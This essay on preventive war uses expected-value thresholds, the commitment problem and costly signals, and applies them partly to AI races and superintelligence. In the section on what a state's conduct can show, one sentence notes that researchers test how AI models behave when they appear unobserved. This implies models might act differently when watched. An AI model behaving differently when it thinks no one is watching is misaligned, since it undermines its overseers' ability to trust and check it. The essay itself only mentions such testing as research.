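A government that plans to wait for a warning must also have a recognisable sign to watch for. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's progress in AI would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. Waiting for a warning would be a much weaker plan for AI than for a missile programme, where a government can watch for a test.

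### Delay and replacement

We have assumed so far that a successful strike removes the danger for good, but many strikes could at best postpone it. According to RAND, permanently ending a state's nuclear threat by force will generally require replacing the government that chose to build the weapons, as well as destroying the weapons and factories. A smaller attack may delay the programme.

Suppose a government fears the next ten years, the risk is the same each year, and a successful raid would delay the weapon by three years. A successful raid would then prevent only 30% of the expected loss. If the raid has a 50% chance of success, s in the formula is effectively 0.15, and the threshold rises from 20% to 67%. A war to overthrow the rival's government might cost 40 and work 80% of the time, which gives a threshold of 50%. So the raid can need stronger evidence of hostility than the war,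 even though it costs less, because it prevents much less of the expected loss. Gray nevertheless prefers raids to invasions, arguing that outsiders cannot feasibly remodel a foreign society.

A delay is more valuable if something useful happens during it, such as a change of leadership, a treaty or the completion of a missile defence. It is less valuable if the target responds by working harder and hiding its programme better. Historians still dispute how much time past strikes gained. A government that plans a raid to gain time should therefore be able to say how it will use that time.

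There is also the possibility that someone else will acquire the capability. The general technology and steady trends that make a forecast reliable also put the capability within reach of other actors. **The more firmly general technology supports a forecast, the less a government may gain by attacking any one of the likely holders.**

How much less depends on the kind of harm. In the earlier example, 20 actors each have an 11% chance of being hostile. If each attack would do separate damage, disarming one actor removes that actor's whole share of the danger, however many others remain. But if the harm can happen only once, as with a pandemic that any of them could start and that would ruin everyone, the chance that it happens is 90.3% with 20 holders and 89.1% with 19, so a perfectly successful strike on one holder reduces the danger by about 1.2 percentage points. With L at 100, the strike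 prevents an expected loss of 1.2 but causes a loss of 10.

The same problem arises in milder form when a country considers slowing its own AI companies. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) is the forecaster Eli Lifland's reply to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

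ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about what the United States could do alone. It puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans' lead. They save time partly through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and partly by adopting methods American laboratories have already proved. If American companies slowed down, their Chinese competitors would have less to copy and would probably slow down too.

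On this account, part of what looks like an independent trend comes from the leader's own work. A government that wants to know whether removing one holder will achieve anything therefore has to ask how the others would reach the capability without it. But even on ChinaTalk's figures, the followers would reach it eventually, and a delay of months helps only someone who can use the time.

Reducing the loss from an attack helps against every possible attacker, so it avoids the problem of replacement. AGI Rideout, a 2026 proposal by researchers at RAND, recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks.) These measures would lower L, the loss in the formula, which raises the threshold for a strike.

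### Very small probabilities of very large losses

Under the rule p > K/(sL), almost any probability will justify a strike if the possible loss is large enough. In *Invading the Moon* (2004), Healy quoted a parody of this reasoning by the Medium Lobster, a satirical blogger, who put the probability of an attack from the moon at five in a billion. The attack would destroy all life on Earth, so the expected loss could still be enormous. By the formula, a strike on the moon that was sure to work would be worthwhile if the loss were more than 200 million times the cost of the strike.

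Governments have used less absurd versions of this argument. The US strategy of 2002 declared that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction". Stern and Wiener's *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006) identifies this as the precautionary principle, which environmental campaigners use to argue that uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious or irreversible danger. Some versions of the principle also shift the burden of proof, as American and British leaders did when they demanded that Iraq show it had no forbidden weapons. Runciman, in the London Review of Books (2004), also saw precaution in Tony Blair's defence of the Iraq war, because Blair's case did not depend on the risk of catastrophe being large.

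Even a one in a thousand chance of losing a million lives deserves serious weight, but a mistaken strike also carries a small chance of catastrophe. Stern and Wiener explain that reducing the chance that a government misses a real threat generally raises the chance that it fights a needless war, and that any intervention can create new dangers.

Let e be the probability that a strike sets off a disaster as large as the one it was meant to prevent, for instance by drawing in a nuclear-armed ally of the target. Striking is then better only when

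p > K/(sL) + e/s

As L grows, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero, but the second does not change. Suppose that the loss is 1,000,000, K is 10, s is 0.5 and the chance of hostile use is 1 in 10,000. The simple rule favours a strike by a wide margin, since its threshold is 1 in 50,000. But if the strike has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an equal disaster, the threshold rises to about 1 in 500, and the government should hold back. The decision now depends almost entirely on the relative size of two tiny probabilities, and it is hard to see how an intelligence agency could estimate either one well enough to compare them.

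The Cato Institute's *Taking Environmentalists Seriously* concludes that the precautionary principle is useless for decisions about war, because both action and inaction carry risks. Quiggin disagrees, and reads the principle as a reason to avoid or postpone whichever option is less well understood. That option is usually war, so the principle would usually favour waiting. This reading seems right when a government can wait without losing much. The principle gives less guidance when waiting would let a rival acquire a weapon that nobody could later take away, because then neither war nor waiting can be undone.

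Stern and Wiener propose comparing all the risks a measure would reduce with all those it would create. They want a White House office to review security measures in this way before the government adopts them, as one already did for environmental and health regulations.

Such a review would treat a war very differently from a precaution that is unlikely to cause a disaster. A vaccine stockpile that costs 1 and would prevent a fifth of the 1,000 lost in an attack is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 0.5%. If nobody attacks, the government loses only the cost of the stockpile.

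## The reply that growing power is itself the threat

A declining state may not need to know what its rival wants today, because the rival will demand more as it grows stronger. On this view, a forecast of the rival's future strength is also a forecast of trouble. The rival need not be unusually aggressive, since states ordinarily use their strength to ask for better terms from neighbours who can no longer refuse.

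People who raise this objection accept that a rival's growth reveals little about its present aims, but they think those aims hardly matter. Levy sums up the reasoning of leaders who think this way as "better now than later". They fear losing bargaining leverage, facing growing demands from the rival and perhaps fighting a later war on worse terms. In Levy's account, the main issue is power, and particular quarrels are secondary.

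War is costly for both sides, and a rising state has every reason to avoid one while it is still weak. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that offering its rival concessions may still not keep the peace, because the rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its greater strength later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects an invasion. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia in 1990, it would have controlled so much oil that the United States would have had to bargain with it from a weaker position, even though Iraq would not have invaded the United States next.

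### A prize divided twice

Suppose two states share the revenue from a disputed province, and that revenue is 1 today and 1 tomorrow. In each period they can agree on a division or fight. War costs each side 0.1, and the winner keeps all the revenue from then on. One state is declining, and its chance of winning a war falls from 0.8 today to 0.2 tomorrow. Both states know all of this.

If they fight today, the declining side can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5, and the rising side 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both would do better under a peaceful deal that gave the declining side 0.8 in each period and the rising side 0.2, for totals of 1.6 and 0.4.

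The rising side would break this deal tomorrow. It could then expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so it would not settle for less, whatever it had promised. That leaves at most 0.3 for the declining side. Even if the rising side gives up the entire prize today, the declining side gets at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 from peace, and it does better by attacking.

Suppose the declining side's chance of winning falls only to 0.5. The rising side could then expect 0.4 from a war tomorrow, which leaves up to 0.6 for the declining side. Peace can give the declining side 1.6 in total, which is better than war.

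That figure is based on the assumption that the declining side gets everything the two sides save by not fighting tomorrow. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes the demands and keeps that saving, so the declining side gets only what it could have won by fighting.

| Declining side's chance of winning tomorrow | War today | Peace, if the declining side gets tomorrow's saving | Peace, if the rising side gets it |
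|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

A moderate decline can therefore lead to war or peace, depending on how hard the rising side is expected to bargain.

The declining side has a commitment problem too. Fearon points out that it would have no need to attack now if it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms. But it would probably lose a later war, so the rising side has little reason to believe it would fight.

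### How large and how fast the shift must be

Robert Powell gave a general condition for this kind of war in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Each side can secure a certain amount by fighting. Add the two amounts together, subtract them from the total value of the prize, and the remainder is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by staying at peace. They will fight if the amount the rising side can secure grows by more than this surplus from one period to the next:

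δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here B is the value of the prize from now on, M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining sides can secure by fighting, and δ is the weight both sides give to the next period compared with this one. In the example, δ is 1 and the surplus is 2 − 0.3 − 1.5 = 0.2. If the declining side's chance falls to 0.2, the amount the rising side can secure grows from 0.3 to 0.7. This increase of 0.4 exceeds the surplus, so there is no deal both sides would keep. If the chance falls only to 0.5, the increase is 0.1, which is less than the surplus.

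Powell also considered a prize that two very patient states divide for ever, where war permanently destroys a fraction d of it. If Δ is the fall in the declining side's chance of winning, they are sure to fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a fall of just over 11 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough. If war destroys 30%, the fall must be about 43 points. If it destroys half or more, no fall is large enough, because the chance of winning cannot drop by more than 100 points. The objection is therefore weak between states that can already devastate each other. It is much stronger for a state that could attack now with little destruction and expects its rival to have nuclear weapons later.

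Krainin (2015) found that relatively slow shifts in power can also cause preventive war if they persist. Suppose that war destroys a tenth of the prize, that both sides value next year's share at 95% of this year's, and that the declining side's chance of winning falls by five points a year, from 80% to 20%. No single year's fall satisfies Powell's condition, but the declining side can expect 72% of the prize's whole future value if it attacks at once. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the entire prize for 12 years (46% of that value) and 28% of what remains, for a total of about 61%, so it does better by attacking.

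Krainin also found that the war may come only after a delay. For instance, a state that expects its decline to begin in five years could accept generous concessions until then and attack just before it weakens.

Deterring a strong rival can also be too expensive to sustain, even if it works. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. Powell recounts that Eisenhower feared the burden might lead to dictatorship at home, and wondered whether duty to future generations required the United States to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". This worry did not depend on the Soviet Union becoming more hostile or even stronger.

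### The dispute, the victory and the forecast

The model starts with a prize that both sides want. Fearon assumes that each side understands the other's motives perfectly, so the declining state knows that its rival would like a larger share and will take one when it can. This assumption is safe in the oil example, since a seller with fewer competitors can be expected to charge more, whoever runs the country. It is less safe when a state says it is content with its borders and may be telling the truth.

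The rival's aims matter again once the declining side is unsure of them. In the two-period example, suppose the rival gives up the whole prize today and tomorrow will either demand 0.7 or settle for 0.2. Peace is then worth 1.3 to the declining side if the rival demands 0.7 and 1.8 if it settles for 0.2. Attacking is better only if the chance of the larger demand is above 60%. If the declining side gets only 0.8 today, the threshold drops to 20%. A forecast that the rival will be stronger does not establish how likely the larger demand is.

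The two sides must also be able to share the prize, or there is no bargain for the commitment problem to prevent. Fearon observes that states can usually make a bargain possible by adding side payments or linking one issue to another. Powell adds that even rivals for an indivisible prize could in principle draw lots, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction, but they fight because the loser of the draw would not accept the result.

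The gains from victory must also last. The example assumes that the winner keeps everything tomorrow, but an attack is worth less if the loser might recover or a third state might take advantage of the winner's exhaustion. Levy notes that a preventive war weakens the attacker as well as its target, and that this is more dangerous when there are several strong powers than when there are only two. If its chance of winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.2, the declining side must expect to keep at least three-quarters of tomorrow's prize after a victory. Otherwise, the best available peace is better. A raid that delays a weapon by a few years may secure much less than three-quarters.

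The declining side must also be right about the shift. Most models of the commitment problem assume that both states know how power will change. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops this assumption and has states estimate future shifts from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars in the revised model, but fewer than the standard models predict.

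The example shows one reason for this. Suppose the declining side's prospects are equally likely to fall to 0.2 or stay at 0.8. Peace would then give it either 1.3 or 1.9, for an average of 1.6, which is more than the 1.5 from war. Attacking would make sense only if that side were at least two-thirds sure of the decline.

### Whether a rising state can bind itself

A rising state that fears attack can give up some of its future power instead of promising not to use it. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains, which reduced their incentive to attack it.

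In the two-period example, the rising side could limit its forces so that its chance of winning tomorrow was just under 0.6 instead of 0.8. It could then expect about 0.5 from a war tomorrow, leaving slightly more than 0.5 for the declining side. If it also gave up the whole prize today, peace would be worth slightly more than 1.5 to the declining side, so that side would have no reason to attack. The rising side would also gain from the limit, getting about 0.5 instead of the 0.3 it could expect from a war today.

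Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, showed that when states have complete information and can negotiate over the sources of their power, shifts in power never lead to war. States sometimes do this by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. If a shift does lead to war, such negotiations must have been impossible or had too many drawbacks. Chadefaux notes that third parties and domestic politics can create these drawbacks. For example, a limit that reassures one of a state's neighbours may leave the state exposed to another.

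Russia before 1914 illustrates the difficulty. Its leaders might have wanted to promise Austria and Germany that they would not push too hard in the Balkans. Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making, because a stronger Russia would have been drawn into a more assertive policy whether or not it wanted to conquer anyone. Reducing the army might have been more convincing, but Russia had other uses for it.

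Giving up a source of power can also create the danger it was meant to remove. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad, because it feared he would use them to press for more. The Soviet Union went to war with Finland that winter. Fearon showed that such bargaining need not end in war if the territory can change hands in small enough pieces. Powell found that war becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, sharply increases the other side's military strength.

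*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the commitment problem to a race for superintelligence. Several writers have proposed ways to make restraint in AI credible. Whatever the technology, a government that cites the commitment problem as a reason to attack should first be able to explain why no verifiable limit would be enough.

### When the rising state chooses whether to arm

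The discussion so far has treated shifts in power as happening on their own, as if they came from population growth. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro instead treated the shift as the result of a state's decision to invest in military power, which changes the prediction a great deal.

Debs and Monteiro found that peace always prevails when decisions are perfectly visible, because the threat of preventive war works as a deterrent. A state considering a programme that would quickly make it much stronger can foresee that its adversary would notice and attack before the programme was finished, so it does not start. The adversary sees that it has not started and has no reason to attack.

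If the state can hide its programme, it may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the weapon only when it is too late for an adversary to stop it. The adversary knows this, so the absence of visible arming no longer reassures it, and it may attack on suspicion. That suspicion will sometimes be wrong, as it was in 2003, when Iraq had no programme.

Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely a state is to launch them against targets that are not arming. If p is now the chance that a suspected state is secretly arming, the rule for when to strike, p > K/(sL), helps explain why, because a higher s lowers the threshold. With the original figures (L = 100, K = 10 and s = 0.5), the threshold is again 20%.

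The government would attack every suspect if more than 20% of them were arming, so secret arming would rarely be worth the trouble. Below 20% it would attack none of them, and more would take the risk. In this simplified case the share tends to settle near 20%, so about four in five attacks on suspicion hit a state that is not arming. If strikes always work, the threshold drops to 10%. Potential cheats are then easier to deter, but the government is willing to attack on weaker evidence, and about nine in ten of its targets are not arming.

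Inspections address the cause of these mistakes, whereas better bombers do not help the government learn which suspected states are arming. A state is less tempted to arm if it cannot do so in secret, and an adversary that can see the state is not arming has less reason to attack.

Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a commentary on this work, contrasts economic growth with a decision to arm. Japan and West Germany grew quickly relative to the United States in the 1980s but chose not to build powerful militaries or nuclear weapons, and Washington never considered them security threats. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would have transformed the relationship by making Iran safe from an American invasion for the first time.

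If Debs and Monteiro are right, the growth that is easiest to forecast is usually too gradual to cause war, and the dangerous shifts come from choices that a forecaster can't predict from a trend alone. Krainin's result makes this less reassuring, since a slow shift can be dangerous if it lasts. A general technology, possibly AI, could also make one country much stronger very quickly without any decision to build a weapon.

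The Iranian example also shows that the word "threat" can cover a loss of power as well as an attack. If Iran became safe from invasion, the United States would lose some of its power over Iran, which would be a real loss to Washington but not an attack on anyone.

### A theory in place of evidence

The commitment problem gives a government a reason to fear a stronger rival even when there is no sign that the rival plans to attack. But that reason depends on the assumption that the rival will use its strength to take more of something the government values. That assumption is a theory about how states use power, and it needs separate evidence.

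Some historical evidence supports this reply. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growth, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so their fear probably made them more willing to risk war rather than causing it by itself. Levy knows of no case in which the preventive motive alone was enough to cause a war. He also points out that Britain did not fight the United States when the Americans overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century.

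The theory is hard to test statistically because it concerns what leaders expected, while most data record only what happened to power afterwards. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* addresses this by modelling expected shifts in power. These shifts help to predict conflict, but they account for less than 1% of the variation in it. War is rare, so a figure this small is unsurprising and doesn't refute the theory, but it does mean that a government would be unwise to predict a war from a rival's growth alone.

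Levy himself accepts that intentions matter. Power is the main issue, but leaders are more likely to choose preventive war if they expect the rival to exploit its new strength, perhaps because of an old rivalry or a territorial dispute. When Egypt bought Czech arms in 1955, Israeli leaders already believed a second war was inevitable, and this belief strengthened their motive to attack first.

The theory also predicts harder bargaining more confidently than it predicts attack, and an attack would do far more harm. Suppose a government faces a 90% chance of losing 5 units through terms that a stronger rival extracts, and a 10% chance of losing 100 through an attack. If it strikes first, it loses 10, and the strike works half the time. On average, the strike would prevent a loss of half of 4.5 + 10, or 7.25, which is less than the 10 lost by striking. A government that combined the 90% chance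 with the loss of 100 would wrongly conclude that it should strike at once. Leaders can easily make this mistake if they say only that the rival's growing power is "a threat".

The objection is therefore most persuasive when the growing power is a named rival with a known grievance. A stronger China will probably press Taiwan harder, because Beijing has openly declared a goal there. But we identify Taiwan as the likely target from that declared goal, and the forecast of Chinese strength only makes the goal more worrying. If we forecast that somebody will be able to make a dangerous pathogen by 2035, we have no known dispute from which to predict that person's demands.

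Britain's path to war in 1939 suggests how much evidence of aims can add to fear of growing power. German power had been growing for years, but Hitler's conduct changed British leaders' view of his aims. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, thought the annexation might be the first step in an eastward expansion but warned against assuming so. Britain went on making concessions. Powell argues that after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, British leaders became increasingly sure that they could not satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

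## What does give evidence of a rival's intentions

Hitler had presented his earlier demands as a way of uniting German speakers in one state. Both a nationalist who wanted only that and a conqueror would have taken Austria and the Sudetenland, the German-speaking edge of Czechoslovakia, so those steps did little to show which he was. But most of the people in the lands that German troops occupied in March 1939 were Czechs. A conqueror was far more likely than a nationalist to take those lands, so British leaders had good reason to change their minds about his aims.

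### Costly signals

A government can say it wants peace whatever it is planning. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo describes the usual advice to ignore such "cheap talk" and look for "costly signals". These acts use up resources a state cannot recover or severely limit what it can do later.

A sacrifice is evidence of peaceful intentions only if a hostile state would lose much more by making it than a peaceful one would, or gain much less. Suppose a reputation for peace is worth 10 to any state, through trade and an end to sanctions. Any state, hostile or peaceful, will then make a sacrifice of less than 10 to earn that reputation.

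| Act | Cost to a peaceful state | Cost to a hostile state | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise peace | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Give aid to a poor country | 3 | 3 | Both |
| Admit inspectors to military sites | 3 | 15 | Only the peaceful state |
| Scrap half the army | 12 | 20 | Neither |

A rival state might promise peace, give aid or accept inspections. Only accepting inspections distinguishes a peaceful state from a hostile one, because inspectors would expose the weapons programme that the hostile state was relying on. Aid costs money, but a hostile state could give it too, so it is no better evidence than a promise.

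A hostile state may also value a peaceful reputation more than a peaceful state does, since it can use one to catch its neighbours unprepared. Suppose the reputation is worth 20 to a hostile state and 10 to a peaceful one, and either would have to spend 12 on a gesture to earn it. Only the hostile state would make the gesture, so the gesture would be evidence of hostility.

Real states are less predictable than this. Suppose that 70% of peaceful states would accept inspection and 10% of hostile ones would, perhaps because they expect to fool the inspectors. If the initial probability of hostility is 10%, it falls to 1.6% when a state accepts and rises to 25% when it refuses. Refusal is weaker evidence than acceptance because many peaceful states also have something to hide.

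### What a state's conduct can show

Secrecy is hard to interpret for the same reason. Rosato observes in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 International Security policy brief, that a state planning aggression may try to look peaceful, while a peaceful state may hide its plans or try to look aggressive to deter attackers. Saddam Hussein told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. Secrecy is stronger evidence of aggressive intentions when a state has no such enemy to deter, or when it refuses an inspection designed to protect its legitimate secrets.

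**Force posture**, meaning what forces a state has and where it puts them, can reveal more about its intentions than the forces' total size. The cuts to Soviet forces in Eastern Europe that Mikhail Gorbachev announced in December 1988 included tank divisions and units trained to cross rivers under fire. An army would need those units more to invade West Germany than to defend itself. A build-up can also be evidence when a state is already much stronger than its neighbours. Extra weapons then add less to its safety, so fear is a less convincing explanation for them.

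Rosato doubts that governments can infer a rival's intentions from its military posture. Delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were offensive, and a great power has so many missions that it needs a mixture of weapons anyway. These are good reasons to distrust broad labels such as "defensive weapon", but they are less convincing when applied to a specific change like Gorbachev's, because a government can ask which war plan the change made harder to carry out.

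Even wanting something that is clearly a weapon, such as a nuclear bomb, is ambiguous evidence of a rival's intentions, because the rival may want it for deterrence. *External Threat and Nuclear Preferences* (Asadzade, 2025) found that strong support for nuclear weapons among people surveyed rose significantly after the confrontation between Iran and Israel. Security concerns and a perceived need for deterrence drove the increase, while motives such as prestige hardly changed. These are survey respondents' opinions, and a government may have other reasons. But the finding shows how an attack can strengthen the desire for a bomb without any new wish to use one aggressively.

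How a state treats weaker neighbours is good evidence of its intentions when it could easily have exploited them. Restraint towards a strong neighbour may only reflect fear of losing a war. Researchers apply a similar idea when they test how AI models behave when they appear to be unobserved. It is less safe to infer unlimited ambition from an invasion. A state may seize a small neighbour because it wants a buffer against a larger enemy, and two members of one American cabinet disagreed over whether the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan for this reason.

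Some military preparations make sense only if an attack is close. In January 2022 American officials reported that Russia had moved blood supplies towards Ukraine. Donated blood keeps for only about six weeks, and troops on an exercise need little of it, so a government that was bluffing had less reason to send it. Evidence this strong usually appears only when an attack is near, so a government acting on a long-range forecast has to rely on the weaker evidence of posture, openness and past conduct.

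### Whether peaceful states can make themselves known

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) that states seeking only security can often prove it. Other governments can judge a state's intentions by its ideology, its treatment of minorities at home and weaker neighbours, and its military policy. Democracies are especially easy to judge because they debate foreign policy in public. Kydd concluded that two states that want only security should rarely fight each other, and that wars usually involve at least one state that really is aggressive.

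The argument is persuasive because a state that doesn't want its neighbours' land loses little by giving up the means to seize it. Such a state also has a strong motive to calm its neighbours, even at some risk. If nearly all peaceful states took the opportunity, failure to take it would be strong evidence of hostility. In the inspection example, if 95% of peaceful states would accept instead of 70%, a refusal would raise the probability of hostility from 10% to 67%, rather than to 25%.

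John Mearsheimer and Rosato take the opposite view. Mearsheimer's theory of offensive realism holds that states have no authority above them to protect them, so their leaders must assume the worst about one another. Rosato's case rests more on the quality of the evidence:

- Only a handful of people know a state's plans for war, even in a democracy, and they can lie about them.
- Great powers rarely make deep cuts in their forces, because doing so might leave them vulnerable. The signals that would be most convincing are therefore the ones they seldom send.
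- Bodies such as the League of Nations and the United Nations have not required members to renounce force explicitly, so joining them proves little.
- A state that wants only security may still plan to get it by eliminating its rivals.

The last of these is the most serious problem for Kydd, because a government could identify its rival's goal correctly and still be wrong about the rival's plan. Rosato adds that new technology, a shift in alliances or new leaders can change a state's intentions. In a later book, Rosato argues that great powers mistrusted each other even in supposed cases of trust, including that of the United States and the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War.

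*Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) is a reply to Rosato's article. Part of the disagreement seems to depend on how much certainty is needed. Rosato asks whether a great power can be *confident* that another is peaceful, and he is probably right that it seldom can. But a government deciding whether to strike doesn't need that confidence. Evidence that moves the probability of hostility from 10% to 1.6%, or to 25%, can change the right decision even if the rival's intentions remain uncertain.

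The possibility of change weakens such evidence but doesn't make it worthless. Suppose there is a one in five chance that new leaders will take over before the weapon is ready, and that they would be hostile with the original probability of 10%. For a state that accepted inspection, the probability of hostility when the weapon is ready is 0.8 × 1.6% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 3%. For a state that refused, it is 22%. If new leaders were certain to take over, both figures would be 10%.

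Rosato's point about change therefore applies to hostile rivals as well as friendly ones. A government cannot know that either will have the same intentions in five years. Rosato predicts that states facing this uncertainty will arm and seek allies, with a danger of crises and possibly war, but he does not conclude that they should attack.

For a government considering an attack, the most useful part of Kydd's argument may be that the government can create evidence instead of waiting for it. It can offer terms that a peaceful rival would lose little by accepting and a hostile one would lose a lot. For example, inspectors from a third country might verify a limit on weapons without giving the other side a list of targets. If the offer would leave even a peaceful rival exposed to attack, a refusal is very weak evidence of hostility.

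### "Judge capabilities, not intentions"

An old rule of military planning is to judge an enemy by what it can do, because its intentions are hard to know and may change suddenly. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, reasoned this way in a report quoted by Yarhi-Milo. He wrote that he did not know why the Soviet Union was building forces beyond the needs of deterrence, but that those forces affected American security regardless.

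The rule works well for preparing a defence. An air-defence network takes years to build, so a government that waits for proof of hostility will probably start too late. If a government builds the network early and its fear proves mistaken, it has wasted money but no one has died.

The rule does not transfer directly to attack. Planning "as if" the rival will attack sets the probability of hostile use, p, at 100%. That is cautious when deciding how many shelters to build, but in the rule for when to strike, p > K/(sL), it would justify attacking every state with the capability whenever a strike was expected, on that assumption, to prevent more harm than it caused. In the earlier example of a broad capability, a government that treated every holder as an enemy would be wrong about 89% of them.

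The other side may take even defensive planning as a sign of hostility. Scobell and He warn that stronger American deterrence can confirm Beijing's belief that the United States means it harm. They also describe a case in which attention to capabilities led American officials to expect too little resistance. The officials assumed that steep tariffs would force China to concede, but China retaliated and accepted high costs rather than appear weak. Knowing how much tariffs could damage the Chinese economy was not enough to predict what Chinese leaders would do.

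### How leaders and intelligence services have judged intentions

Governments do not always follow the planners' rule or look for costly signals. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials, to find out what evidence American and British governments had used to judge an adversary's intentions. She compared three explanations. The first was that observers rely on military capabilities, and the second was that they rely on costly behaviour such as invasions and treaties. The third, her own "selective attention thesis", was that leaders notice vivid information and whatever fits their existing theories, while intelligence agencies rely on what they know best, which is usually weapons.

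The Carter administration is a good test because its members saw the same Soviet conduct and disagreed about what it meant. The Soviet Union was building up its forces and intervened, mostly at a low level or covertly, in 26 conflicts between 1975 and 1980. By early 1979 Brzezinski was convinced that Moscow had an expansionist "grand design". The secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought it was only exploiting opportunities. In 1978 Brzezinski had sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant, and it did not mention military capabilities.

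Carter sided with neither man until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He then said the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else during his time in office. Yarhi-Milo attributes this partly to Carter feeling personally betrayed, since he believed he had reached a frank understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna six months earlier. Vance called the same invasion an "aberration" and thought its main motive was defensive.

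American intelligence agencies concentrated on weapons instead. In a 1978 estimate, they predicted that assertive Soviet behaviour would probably continue as long as Moscow saw its own strength growing and the West's declining. The agencies disagreed about Soviet aims, but those that rated Soviet power more highly also expected more aggression. They filled a gap in their knowledge with the theory that growing power is itself the threat. George Tenet, a later CIA director, admitted that intelligence is always better at "counting heads than divining what is going on inside them".

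Costly signals had mixed results at the end of the Cold War, which should have been an easy case for them. Gorbachev accepted larger cuts than the Americans in intermediate-range missiles, withdrew from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections. By 1988 President Reagan had decided that Soviet intentions had changed. He cited some of these acts, but he also relied on his liking for Gorbachev, whom he met at four summits, and on gestures that required little sacrifice from Moscow, such as exit permits for people whose names Reagan had handed over. The defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same missile treaty and withdrawal and did not change his mind at all. Weinberger's response fits Rosato's theory much better than Reagan's does.

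The intelligence agencies explained Gorbachev's early initiatives mainly as a response to the Soviet Union's relative decline. They also overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defence spending in the 1980s, which led them to overstate Soviet hostility.

Yarhi-Milo's third case is British judgement of Nazi Germany. The three cases strongly supported her explanation and gave mixed support to the other two. She did not try to establish who had been right, and all three cases concern Western democracies judging non-democratic rivals. Still, personal impressions can mislead. Neville Chamberlain came back from his first meeting with Hitler, in September 1938, believing that Hitler would keep his word. Yet leaders often rely on such meetings and ignore their own experts, according to an interview with Yarhi-Milo in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*.

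These findings are a problem for any government that plans to act on a capability forecast, because the agencies best able to produce the forecast also tend to infer hostile aims from it. If they report that a rival's arsenal is growing and that the rival is becoming more aggressive, leaders may count this as two pieces of evidence when the second is only an interpretation of the first. Leaders should ask what the agencies would have concluded about the rival's aims if they had not known the size of the rival's forces.

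### What the public infers from a rival's government

Survey experiments can separate a country's capability from other information about the country. Tomz and Weeks explain in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* (2025) that early experiments, including one they published in 2013, described an unnamed country on the brink of developing nuclear weapons. British and American respondents all received much the same capability forecast, but some read that the country was a democracy and others read that it was not.

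Respondents in the 2013 experiment were less willing to strike the democracy, by a little over ten percentage points in both countries. They found it less threatening and had more moral objections to attacking it. These two beliefs explained most of the difference, while expectations about losses and success explained little. The exact contribution of perceived threat is less certain, because the researchers assigned the type of government at random but could only measure how threatened people felt.

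In early 2023 researchers repeated the experiment in seven democracies, with about 3,000 attentive respondents in each. The average effect was roughly half the original. It was clear in Brazil, Germany, Israel, Japan and the United States, less certain in Nigeria and absent in India. The researchers suspected that Indians did not expect peace from a democratic neighbour because of their experience with Pakistan, which has been a democracy for significant parts of its history. Respondents in India also expressed the weakest support for democratic norms.

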